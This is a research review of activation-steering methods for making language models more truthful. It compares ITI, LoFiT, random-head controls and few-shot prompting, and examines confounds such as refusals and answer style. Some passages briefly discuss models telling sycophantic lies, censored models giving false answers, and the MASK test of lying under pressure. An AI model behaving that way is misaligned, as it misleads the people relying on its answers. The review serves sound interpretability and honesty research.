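The variable strength may also help random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment. A constant offset is the same for every question, while a variable one can use information from the other heads in the layer. This would fit the large gap on Llama 2-7B, but on the other two models random heads can come close to selected ones even with constant offsets, so the extra information is not always necessary.

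The number of trained values probably isn't the reason. LoFiT trains 4,096 values for 32 heads in Llama 2-7B, and Wang and Veitch train 4,224 for a single head in Alpaca. But LoFiT uses all of its values as offsets added to the heads' outputs, while the single-head edit uses 97% of its values to set the strength of the edit.

Differences between the models could also explain the results. Alpaca is instruction-tuned, whereas Yin and colleagues used base models. An instruction-tuned model might already have a general tendency to answer carefully, which edits in many parts of the model could trigger. One could separate these explanations by training both kinds of offset at the same random heads of the same model and scoring the results on both measures.

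### What a successful edit proves about location

Wang and Veitch question a common argument in interpretability research. Researchers choose a location in the model by a rule of thumb, such as probe accuracy, and edit the model there. When the behaviour changes as expected, they take this as evidence that the location is responsible for the behaviour. The argument works only if the edit would have been less likely to succeed elsewhere. If edits to random sets of heads succeed about as often, success at the selected set is not evidence that those heads are responsible.

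Passing the test is weak evidence that a particular head is responsible for truthfulness. Suppose a responsible head would always pass, while a random head passes 5 times in 24. A pass is then 4.8 times as likely at a responsible head as at a random one. This would make someone a little more confident about a head they already suspected, but it wouldn't be enough to identify one head among 1,024.

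In its weakest sense, "localisation" means only that an edit at some location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit proves. In its strongest sense, it means that the location is necessary for the behaviour or is the only place that controls it. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would require something close to the strongest sense. Wang and Veitch accept that there may be useful senses in between, but they think any of these would require the location to be better than a random one.

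Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had found a similar mismatch for individual facts, such as which country a university is in. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. This method scrambles the model's input, restores the original activations at one point in the network and measures how much of the correct answer's probability comes back. They then edited each fact at different layers to see whether edits worked best where tracing had located the fact.

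They did not. At the layer that the editing method uses by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. As with Wang and Veitch's single heads, location mattered, but the method for finding the right location didn't identify it. (Much of the effect of layer may come from the last one, since average success was above 96% at the others.)

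Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model has built up at other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that tracing measures where the model carries a fact in normal use, not where an edit can change it.

Defenders of localisation can use the same distinction to answer Wang and Veitch. Training may install a behaviour at a site that didn't previously carry it. In that case, success at random heads shows how easily the model can be changed, not where it represented truth before the edit. The selected heads could still be the ones the model normally uses.

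LoFiT's results on other tasks support this reply. Training offsets at random heads raised accuracy on CLUTRR's family puzzles from 60.2% to 86.0% on Gemma-7B, from 64.7% to 88.0% on Llama 2-7B and from 64.7% to 90.7% on Llama 2-13B. All three scores are slightly higher than those for probe-selected heads. Training offsets at random heads can therefore improve family reasoning as well as truthfulness, and it seems unlikely that a small random set of heads was already responsible for both.

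Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found a similar contrast between trained and untrained vectors. A task vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without seeing examples of it. Researchers usually extract one from the model's activations on a prompt that does contain examples, but extracted vectors work poorly in late layers. Yang and colleagues trained vectors directly on Llama 3.1-8B, and these did better at every layer and also worked at other positions in the text.

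They also found that the later layers act on an added vector in a mostly linear way, rotating and stretching it. Vectors added early get rotated towards directions that favour the task's answers, while vectors added late mainly get larger. Training can therefore find a vector for each layer that the remaining layers will turn into one that favours those answers, even if the model didn't previously use that layer for the task.

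Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain that an edit can also mislead by seeming to change a feature the model uses while actually activating a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally plays no part in the behaviour. They connect this to rank-one fact edits and offer it as an explanation for the kind of mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. Wang and Veitch's edits are also rank-one, so they could work the same way, though nobody has shown that they do.

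The reply keeps the claim about the selected heads from being disproved, but accepting it also means accepting Wang and Veitch's main point. If training can install truthfulness almost anywhere, a successful trained edit at the selected heads doesn't show that truthfulness was already there.

The mean-difference offsets are better evidence for the selected heads than trained offsets are. They come from the model's existing activations and are not optimised to change its answers, so they are less able to introduce new behaviour. Noisy offsets at the random heads could explain part of the selected heads' advantage, but probably only where the probe is barely better than chance.

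Many random heads may also have a mean difference that accurately separates true answers from false ones but has little effect on the output. The selected heads would then be special only in that this direction also influences what the model writes. One could test this by measuring the cosine between the trained offset and the mean difference at each head. If the cosine were clearly higher at the selected heads, training would have rediscovered a direction already present in the model's activations. If it were near zero at every head, the trained offsets would probably work in some other way.

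### Other evidence about which heads matter

Later work also finds that the choice of heads affects results, but most of it doesn't compare the chosen heads with random ones. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns which heads to edit together with the edits themselves. Its method outperforms three other ways of selecting heads, especially when training data is scarce. This is consistent with the idea that training can make many heads work if it has enough examples, and that choosing heads well reduces how many examples it needs. Repeating Wang and Veitch's experiment with 50 or 100 pairs instead of 6,560 would show whether the same holds for truthfulness.

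*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) selects heads whose outputs are largely made up of directions that favour words related to the target, such as insults if the aim is to reduce toxicity, and steers only along those directions. On three models with toxicity scores between 0.13 and 0.24, this cut the score to below 0.03. ITI lowered the score on one model, from 0.237 to 0.102, but raised it on the other two. The result suggests that a head's influence on the output is a better guide to steering than its probe accuracy, as one would expect if offsets work mainly by what they write. However, the comparison doesn't include random heads, and it changes the direction as well as the heads.

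If information about correctness is spread across many heads, there may be no small set of heads to find. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* tested this on a model with 960 heads. The researchers trained a small neural network on each head to predict whether an answer was correct, beyond what the model's own confidence already predicted. No head explained more than 10% of the variation. The best 526 heads together made up 80% of the total contribution from all heads. If every head had contributed equally, it would have taken 768, so the information was only mildly concentrated.

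Removing a head's output adds nothing to the model, so it avoids the problem of installed behaviour. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies this test to five heads that seem to help a small model copy text. Removing them had an average effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability) on new examples. Removing matched random heads from the same layers had an average effect of 0.029, and none of 1,000 random draws reached 0.412.

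It was less clear that the five heads mattered for copying in particular. Removing them affected copying by 0.139 nats more than it affected arithmetic. This difference was within the range for random heads, where the middle 90% of draws fell between −0.130 and 0.163. The five heads may instead be important for many tasks.

A similar experiment on truthfulness would remove the probe-selected heads' outputs, or only the part of each output along the mean-difference direction. It would then check whether the model's answers become less truthful than when the same amount is removed from matched random heads. It would also test the model on an unrelated task, to check whether it had become worse in general. A drop specific to truthfulness would be evidence that the model normally relies on the probe-selected heads. If there were no drop, other heads might have been carrying the same information.

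## Comparing steering with few-shot prompting

Few-shot prompting was already an effective way to get true answers when ITI appeared. Research at Anthropic, which Li and colleagues cite, had found that putting 50 TruthfulQA examples in the prompt improved truthfulness much more than reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

### Giving both methods the same questions

The experimenter draws a small set of TruthfulQA questions for both methods to use, then tests both methods on the remaining questions. For few-shot prompting, the experimenter puts each drawn question and a true answer to it before the test question. ITI uses the true and false reference answers to the same drawn questions to find its heads and directions.

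*TRACESTEER* (2026), which introduces a newer steering method, has a typical prompting baseline. The examples are training questions drawn with a fixed random seed, each paired with the answer that TruthfulQA lists as best. The fixed seed makes the experiment repeatable, but another set of examples might score several points higher or lower, so averaging over several sets is safer.

The two methods get different information from the same questions. Five per cent of TruthfulQA is 41 questions, so a prompt with one answer per question contains 41 true answers and no false ones. ITI uses about 300 labelled answers to those questions, more than half of them false. But the prompt gives the model the full text of its examples, including facts about particular myths, while ITI reduces all the answers to one constant vector per steered head.

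Both methods should also be tuned equally. Li and colleagues used a further 5% of the questions to choose the number of heads and the strength α. Prompting also has settings to tune, such as the number and order of examples, so tuning only ITI puts prompting at a disadvantage.

Near-duplicate questions are another problem. Several TruthfulQA questions describe a little-known person called Elon or Hillary and ask for the surname, which is never Musk or Clinton. One such example in the prompt could teach the model to avoid the famous surname in all the others. Keeping each category entirely on one side of the split prevents this.

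### What Li and colleagues found

Li and colleagues ran the comparison on LLaMA-7B with 5% of the questions. They used so few because few-shot prompting has to fit all its examples into the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. In the table, Info is True × Info divided by True.

| Method | True × Info (%) | True (%) | Info (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
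| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 |

Few-shot prompting beat ITI by 6 points on True × Info, but the two were almost level on truth alone. ITI would have scored 49.1% if all its answers had been informative, so uninformative answers account for 5.6 of the 6 points. Supervised fine-tuning, which retrained the whole model to prefer the true answers, reduced informativeness even more.

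The real gap may be wider because a refusal counts as true. If all of ITI's uninformative answers were refusals, 37.7% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 49.5% for prompting.

Adding ITI to few-shot prompting raised the True score by 4 points and lowered Info by about the same amount, and True × Info rose by 1.9 points. If the uninformative answers were again all refusals, the share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed, at 49.6%. The scores are averages over three runs, and Li and colleagues give no standard deviations for the prompting conditions. In their comparison of directions, the score for ITI alone had a standard deviation of 5 points, so the 1.9-point gain could easily be noise.

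Prompting's advantage is clearest on multiple choice, where a model can't gain by refusing. The examples raised MC1 by 6.8 points. ITI raised it by 0.2 points, or fewer than two questions, and gave no further gain when combined with the examples. With so few labelled questions, ITI changed what the model wrote but hardly changed how it ranked the reference answers.

More data might not have helped ITI much. In the experiment that used half of the questions, its True × Info was no higher (42.3%, at a slightly different strength), although MC1 rose to 28.8%. When Li and colleagues varied the size of the training set, truthfulness levelled off early.

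ITI alone gained 13 points and few-shot prompting alone gained 19, but together they gained only 21. Both methods may change the same thing inside the model, or a small model may not know the answers to many of the remaining questions. The ITI settings may also have suited the combination badly, since Li and colleagues chose the heads and directions using activations recorded without a prompt before the question. Retuning α with the few-shot examples in place would test this last possibility.

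### Gaps in the 2023 comparison

It is unclear how many examples the prompt contained. The main text says the methods used 5% of the questions, but the appendix says the few-shot prompt included 10% of the samples. The larger figure may combine the 5% for training with the 5% for validation. However, a TruthfulQA question and answer take up roughly 30 tokens, so 5% (41 examples) would need about 1,200 tokens and 10% (82 examples) about 2,500. LLaMA-7B's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, so 5% is more likely.

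Every condition, including the unsteered model, used the standard prompt with its "I have no comment" instruction. That prompt also contains six trivia questions with answers, including one about the square root of a banana, whose answer is "I have no comment." The few-shot score therefore measures what TruthfulQA examples add to an instruction and six unrelated examples, not the total effect of prompting. ITI may also have benefited from having a standard refusal available, and the same steering might have produced different answers without that instruction.

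Li and colleagues didn't include random directions in this comparison. They tested random directions in the experiment with half of the questions, where they barely changed the score. Random directions probably wouldn't have come close to prompting here, but testing every arm on the same questions in a single experiment would make the comparison direct.

They also left out KL divergence for the prompting arms, probably because they measured it on ordinary web text, where a list of questions and answers would be out of place. One could measure it on neutral questions by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the examples, then choose α so that ITI shifts these probabilities as much as the prompt does.

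In the best-known ITI result, Li and colleagues doubled Alpaca's True × Info score, but they tested few-shot prompting only on LLaMA-7B. Unlike Alpaca, LLaMA-7B is not instruction-tuned, so Alpaca might have responded to examples quite differently.

### Why a better prompt doesn't count against the direction

Prompting beat ITI, but we can infer little from this about whether θ represents truth. If the model does use θ to favour true answers, good examples could work by moving the activations of the probe-selected heads along θ, further for some questions than for others. ITI applies the same shift to every question and token, so it could lose to the prompt even though both use the same heads and direction. Likewise, if steering beats a prompt, the steered direction might still encode only caution.

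*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) provides some evidence that steering with a constant strength only roughly imitates a prompt. It treats the effect of a prompt as a form of activation steering and trains simple models to reproduce it. It found that popular steering methods change activations differently than prompts do, and that steering works better when its strength varies from token to token. The resulting method compared well with prompting on personas and on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can include a given concept in its answers. Prompting was still better for complex instructions. These results don't concern truthfulness, but a similar analysis could show whether ITI fails because the direction θ is wrong or because the steering strength doesn't vary enough between tokens.

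A more direct test would look for the prompt's effect at the probe-selected heads:

1. Give the model the same question and answer with and without the examples, and measure how far the examples move each head's activations along θ.
2. Repeat the measurement along random directions and at random heads.
3. With the examples in place, undo the movement along θ and let the model write new answers. As a control, undo an equally large movement along a random direction.

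If undoing the movement along θ removed much more of the prompt's benefit than the control did, that would be good evidence that the prompt works partly through those heads. Undoing the movement would also avoid pushing the activations into a range that ordinary text never produces.

Varying steering strength and the number of examples together can show how the two methods interact. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) does this for personas, using 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts, and fits a four-parameter model to the results. A similar grid for truthfulness would show how many added examples have the same effect as ITI at a given strength, and whether that number shrinks when the prompt already contains many examples.

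### Finding out what the examples do

A gain from few-shot prompting can have several causes, just as a gain from steering can. Extra arms can separate them.

| Arm | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No instruction and no examples | How much does the standard prompt contribute? |
| A plain instruction to be truthful | Does the model need examples? |
| Unrelated questions with correct answers, equal in number and length | Would any examples do? |
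| TruthfulQA questions with false answers | Do the examples have to be true? |
| TruthfulQA examples and ITI with random directions | Does ITI's extra gain depend on θ? |

Few-shot examples with false answers serve much the same purpose as reversing a steering vector. If they lower the score while examples with true answers raise it, the model is probably copying the kind of answer in the prompt. If both raise the score, the example questions alone may be enough to signal that the test contains trick questions.

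*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which unrelated examples made a difference. The Chinese models it studied often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, although their occasional correct answers show that they have the relevant knowledge. The test set had 90 questions, and another model rated each answer's honesty from 0 to 100.

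To build few-shot prompts, Casademunt and colleagues had each model answer TruthfulQA questions, kept the correct answers and put 16 of them into the prompt. This was one of the most reliable ways to get honest answers. But honesty also rose notably when the prompt contained the model's responses to random chat requests unrelated to truthfulness. They conclude that most of the effect may come from filling the context with earlier conversation, which seems to weaken the model's censorship.

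The same explanation may not apply to LLaMA-7B, which had no comparable training to withhold answers and already had six unrelated examples in its standard prompt. Still, the experiment shows that few-shot prompting can improve results on a truthfulness test without true examples. The number of examples also needs tuning, since honesty in the experiment peaked at 16 examples and fell with more.

### Comparisons on newer models

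Two recent papers compare steering to a plain instruction on TruthfulQA and reach different conclusions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) had models write answers and scored them on True × Info. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) had the model choose between one true and one false answer.

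| Model | Measure | No intervention (%) | Instruction (%) | Best steering method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | True × Info | 51.8 | 58.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | True × Info | 79.5 | 71.9 | 92.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Two options | 66 | 73 | 69 |

Xenos and colleagues start from a mean difference, remove the parts it shares with unrelated variation in the activations, and add the resulting vector to the residual stream at one layer. Even ordinary mean-difference steering beat the instruction on Gemma, by 84.8% to 71.9%.

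The flaw in True × Info can't explain the steering method's lead over few-shot prompting. On Llama, a product of 80.3% means that at least 79% of the steered answers were both true and informative, however the two properties overlap. A product of 58.7% means that at most 77% of the prompted answers were both. On Gemma, the minimum for steering is 92% and the maximum for prompting is 85%.

The prompting arm was weak, however. It used a short instruction without examples, and on Gemma it did worse than no instruction. The paper's sample instruction is to focus on "incorporating" a concept throughout the responses, which suits a topic such as fishing better than truthfulness. Xenos and colleagues also picked the best-scoring steering strength without using separate questions. Choosing the best of eleven strengths this way might add a few points by chance, but it would not add twenty.

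Guardieiro and colleagues chose their settings on separate questions, which is fairer to prompting. The model scored 73% when instructed to select the factually correct answer, and between 61% and 69% with five steering methods, including one they credit to Li and colleagues. Each score is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the instruction's lead is weak evidence that prompting works better. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction left the score at 73%.

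Their experiment is unusual because it includes both a random-direction control and an instruction. Averaged over TruthfulQA and a trivia benchmark, random steering scored 53.5%, no intervention 59.0% and the instruction 62.5%. None of the five steering methods averaged above no intervention. The uncertainty of about 7 points is too large to distinguish the methods, but the results give no sign that steering helped.

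The two papers may disagree because steering changes the answers a model writes more than its choices between given answers, as happened with ITI on LLaMA-7B. The papers also used different models and steering methods. Neither put TruthfulQA examples in the prompt, so neither repeated the 2023 comparison in which few-shot prompting outperformed ITI.

Casademunt and colleagues compared few-shot prompting with steering on two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The three most reliable methods were few-shot prompting, fine-tuning, and sampling without the usual chat format. Steering was less reliable. They tuned both prompting and steering on the same ten questions, but the examples in the prompt came from TruthfulQA, while the steering vector came from 306 pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the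 effect of the data.

For larger models, the evidence covers one method at a time. Casademunt and colleagues found that few-shot prompting made DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B much more honest, but they didn't test steering because the models were too big. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie. The reported results don't include a prompting condition. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering*, a post that reports the same rise from 53.6% to 81.2%, acknowledges that two earlier evaluations found prompting better than steering.

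MASK would be a good place to add a prompting baseline. Its prompts already pressure the model to lie, so an honesty instruction would have to counteract that pressure, while a steering vector acts on the activations directly. If steering has a practical advantage over prompting, it may be in cases like this, where someone else controls part of the prompt.

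## Checking for abstention, answer style and narrow transfer

A direction could beat random directions on TruthfulQA because it encodes caution or a habit of contradicting myths, rather than truth. To tell these explanations apart, we have to work out what else each one predicts and check whether the answers show it.

### Abstention

"I have no comment" counts as true, so it helps to track how often the model gives this reply. Li and colleagues counted these replies at different steering strengths (α) and found that stronger steering made the model more truthful but less helpful. True × Info rose with α and then fell. They recommend a higher α for users who mind a false answer more than an unhelpful one.

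Their count misses refusals that are worded differently. In the full list of LLaMA-7B's answers, the steered model also wrote "The answer is not known" and "The world's favourite airline is not known." It would be safer to have a person or another model label every reply as an answer or a refusal. The unsteered replies need the same labels, because steering can also remove refusals. When asked what rainbows taste like, the unsteered model had no comment, while the steered one replied, "Rainbows do not have a taste." On the 13 advertising questions, steering reduced the "I have no comment" replies from three to two, but the number of answers counted as true rose by four.

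Reporting True and Info separately shows how much abstention could matter overall. In the table below, each cell gives the score without steering and then with ITI. The last column is True + Info − 100, the smallest possible share of answers that were both true and informative. The actual share equals this minimum if every uninformative answer was a refusal and so counted as true.

| Model | True (%) | Info (%) | True × Info (%) | Both, at minimum (%) |
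|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 54.5 | 96.7 → 93.3 | 30.5 → 50.8 | 28.3 → 47.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99.4 → 97.7 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.1 → 64.3 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 92.6 → 83.5 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 48.2 → 72.1 |
| Llama 2-7B | 35.7 → 52.3 | 92.7 → 81.4 | 33.1 → 42.6 | 28.4 → 33.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | 38.6 → 46.9 | 93.9 → 78.5 | 36.3 → 36.8 | 32.5 → 25.4 |

The first three rows are from Li and colleagues. The LLaMA-7B row is a single run, which scored higher than the 45.1% True in their comparison of directions. Abstention explains very little of the Alpaca result, since at most 32.7% of the unsteered answers were both true and informative, compared with at least 64.3% of the steered ones. The same calculation gives a gain in true and informative answers of at least about 16 points each for LLaMA-7B and Vicuna, another instruction-tuned version of LLaMA.

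The last two rows, from Yin and colleagues, are much less favourable to ITI. On Llama 2-13B, Info fell by 15.4 points while True rose by only 8.3, so refusals could account for the whole rise in True. On Llama 2-7B, the share of answers that were both true and informative could have risen by as much as 24 points or fallen by as much as 2. LoFiT's trained offsets did better, with 67.2% true and 87.5% informative answers on Llama 2-7B. At least 54.7% of answers were therefore both, well above the highest share possible for the unsteered model. On Llama 2-13B, 67.5% of LoFiT's answers were true and 90.7% were informative.

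Part of the disagreement about ITI may come from the judge. Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind GPT-judge. Their prompt accepts some refusals as informative. Declining to name the winner of the 2032 US presidential election scores 1.0, while declining to say what happens if you smash a mirror scores 0.1. The written rule contradicts itself, but these two examples make the intention clear. A lenient rule can't explain why Info fell, but it means Info may understate the number of refusals.

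Experimenters should count refusals in the random-direction arm too, ideally at equal KL divergence, since Sadeghi and Becker found that steering in random directions can also increase "I don't know" replies. An experimenter could also build an abstention direction from the average difference between refusals and real answers to the same questions. Removing this component from θ and steering again would show how much of the gain depends on it.

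### Answer style and the judge

A steered model can get undeserved credit for truthfulness even when it doesn't abstain. TruthfulQA has 46 "confusion" questions, which describe a little-known person, place or thing that shares part of its name with a famous one. In the published LLaMA-7B answers, ITI changed the answers to 13 of these questions from false to true, but none of the 13 new answers gives the right name.

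One question describes a venture capitalist called Steve, whose surname is Jurvetson. The unsteered model answered "Steve Jobs", which counted as false. The steered model wrote, "Steve Jobs was the co-founder of Apple and the CEO of NeXT." This counted as true, presumably because it is accurate, although it describes the wrong man. Six more of the 13 answers also describe the wrong famous person, university or theorem. Three are refusals, two are fragments ("Jennifer" and "New"), and one makes up a history for a football team.

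Unsteered answers sometimes got credit for the same reason, but ITI made these longer, encyclopedia-like answers more common. Reporting Info separately wouldn't necessarily catch them, since a judge could easily rate a sentence about Steve Jobs as informative. The 13 answers are a small part of the overall gain of about 187 questions in this run, but they show that some of the gain came from a change in style.

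Denial is another style that scores well on TruthfulQA, because many of its questions assume a myth. When asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the unsteered model said that Salieri killed him. The steered model said that Salieri "was not a contemporary of Mozart", which is also false but was counted as true. One of Yin and colleagues' examples asks why snakes stretch out near other animals, with warmth as the reference answer. Llama 2-7B with ITI replied that snakes don't stretch out near other animals.

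However, LLaMA-7B still answered that humans landed on the moon in 1969 when steered with ITI, so the steering didn't make it deny everything. A fair test for denial would use many questions where the true answer is yes or is surprising, and check whether steering makes those answers worse.

LoFiT's trained offsets also show signs of encoding answer style. Yin and colleagues multiplied individual offsets by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, which shows the words each offset would favour if it went straight to the output. Some of the TruthfulQA offsets favoured "actual", "except", "rarely" and "particularly", words that people use to qualify a claim. Running the same check on ITI's offsets takes minutes. The check is only suggestive, because later layers can change an offset's effect.

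Li and colleagues' blind human check of the judge found no bias towards steered answers, which they attributed to ITI not drastically changing the style of the text. The confusion questions are a reason to check for this bias more closely.

If the judge's True scores are 3 points too high both with and without steering, the errors cancel and don't affect the gain. If they are 2 points too high for unsteered answers and 8 points too high for steered ones, 6 points of the gain come from the judge's error. The human check should therefore report the judge's error in each arm, including the random-direction arm. Raters could spend most of their time on answers that steering changed from false to true or from true to false, because only those affect the gain.

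**Separating style from truth.** Human ratings can't show whether θ itself contains style. Suppose that being true adds a vector $t$ to a head's average activation and that containing a denial adds a vector $s$. If 60% of the true answers contain a denial but only 30% of the false ones do, the mean difference is

$$\mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}} = (t + 0.6\,s) - 0.3\,s = t + 0.3\,s .$$

If $s$ is four times as long as $t$, the style component is longer than the truth component. Steering along this direction would make the model deny more things, which could look like a gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA. This is a realistic risk because surface features alone predicted the true answers well in *Judging by the Cover*.

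Balanced data avoids the problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used statements that can be true or false with or without a "not". "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Estonia" are both true, while "Riga is in Estonia" and "Riga is not in Latvia" are both false. With all four kinds of statement, an experimenter can compute a direction for truth and another for denial:

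$$t = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{T,D}-\mu_{F,D}) + (\mu_{T,A}-\mu_{F,A})\big], \qquad s = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{T,D}-\mu_{T,A}) + (\mu_{F,D}-\mu_{F,A})\big].$$

$T$ and $F$ stand for true and false, and $D$ and $A$ for denial and affirmation. The same design works for length or tone, for example with short and long versions of the same true and false answers.

The experimenter then steers the same heads along $t$, along $s$ and along random directions, all at equal KL divergence. If steering along $s$ raises True × Info nearly as much as steering along the original θ, style alone can explain much of the gain. If steering along $t$ keeps most of the gain and steering along $s$ has little effect, that style is probably not responsible, though another style might be.

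It is tempting to skip the steering and just measure the cosine between θ and the style direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, show why this can mislead. They trained classifiers on many kinds of true and false text in Llama-3.3-70B. For most pairs, the ordinary cosine between the two classifiers' directions was close to zero, even when a classifier trained on one kind of text worked almost perfectly on the other. They propose a version weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

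$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}} .$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two directions' readings on the same texts. It explained 98% of the variation in how well classifiers transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A near-zero ordinary cosine between θ and a style direction is therefore weak evidence that θ doesn't detect style. The weighted cosine better measures what a direction detects, but not what it does when added to the model, so it can't replace the steering test.

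### Transfer to other benchmarks

A direction could also be specific to TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues found gains in most of the benchmark's categories, and no single category accounted for them. But they split the questions at random, so the training half usually included questions from the same categories as the test half. Holding out whole categories would be a stricter test, and using other benchmarks would be stricter still.

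Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA unchanged to Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects). For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and the model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Yin and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2-7B-Chat.

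| Model | Steering | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 46.6 | 89.6 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | ITI | 51.3 | 91.1 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | None | 62.9 | 76.5 | 40.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | ITI | 60.6 | 72.7 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | LoFiT | 64.4 | 76.7 | 40.5 |

ITI raised all three scores on LLaMA-7B but lowered them all on Llama 2-7B-Chat. It still raised the chat model's TruthfulQA MC1 from 33.7% to 40.0%, so the benefit there was narrow. LoFiT raised MC1 much further, to 54.5%, without lowering the other scores. Adapting a model to TruthfulQA therefore does not have to lower its scores elsewhere.

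Neither experiment included random directions, which makes both the gains and the losses hard to interpret. Guessing between the two answers would score 50% on Natural Questions. Unsteered LLaMA-7B scored below that, so any disturbance that made its choices more random would have raised its score. ITI raised the score to 51.3%, which is within sampling error of 50%. Such a disturbance could also explain all three losses on the chat model, because its scores started above chance and fell towards it.

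It can't so easily explain the other two gains on LLaMA-7B. TriviaQA rose from 89.6% to 91.1% and MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, both moving further from chance (50% for TriviaQA and 25% for MMLU). The MMLU gain is the best evidence for transfer in either experiment. Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU improved because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's. If so, MMLU is a less demanding test of transfer, although Natural Questions improved by about the same amount.

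These tests are also multiple-choice, so they don't show whether steering makes written answers to ordinary questions more accurate or more evasive. In a better transfer test, the model would write answers, researchers would count the refusals, and the controls would include random directions matched to ITI by KL divergence.

### General and specific truth directions

A direction that fails to transfer may still be related to truth. A model could have separate truth directions for historical facts and for logic, with or without a general one. Ying and colleagues argue that general and domain-specific directions coexist.

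Their main data covers five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They added sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In another set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

Classifiers trained on any of the five types worked well on the other four, but were barely better than chance on sycophantic lies and the "dishonest person" statements, with an AUC of about 0.55. A classifier trained on the "dishonest person" data had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to label true statements as false. But a classifier trained on all the data did well on every type. So there is a direction that works for all the data, even though training on one type often fails to find it.

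To separate general from specific directions, Ying and colleagues used a method they call Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection):

1. Train a classifier on all types of data together and record its direction, $v$, scaled to length one.
2. Remove that direction from every activation $x$ by replacing $x$ with $x - (v\cdot x)\,v$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, and each works on all types of data.
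4. With the general directions gone, remove directions that only some of the types share. Then train on one type at a time.

The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the data. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate on their own type of truth and close to chance on the others. Ying and colleagues also erased everything that linearly predicted one type and retrained the classifiers. The retrained classifiers still worked on their own type but transferred to only some of the others, which suggests that many directions are neither fully general nor fully specific.

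They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 14 specific directions and one general direction, adding each at a single layer. The test had 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. For each question, they took the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong})$$

before and after steering. Most of the specific directions increased this difference, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one with a specific direction and 7% less likely with the general one.

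The effective specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely without changing the probability of the correct one. The general direction made both more likely, but increased the probability of the wrong one more. (One sentence in the appendix describes the effective directions as suppressing the correct answer, which is evidently a misprint.) Steering had hardly any effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer. It mainly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured.

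Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction failed because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, whereas SimpleQA tests only facts. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the general direction might do better on a test where a user pushes the model towards a false answer. They also suggest that a general direction may be only a blend of specific ones, useful for detecting falsehoods but not used by the model to produce its answers. Steering along the general direction on several kinds of test would help to decide between these explanations.

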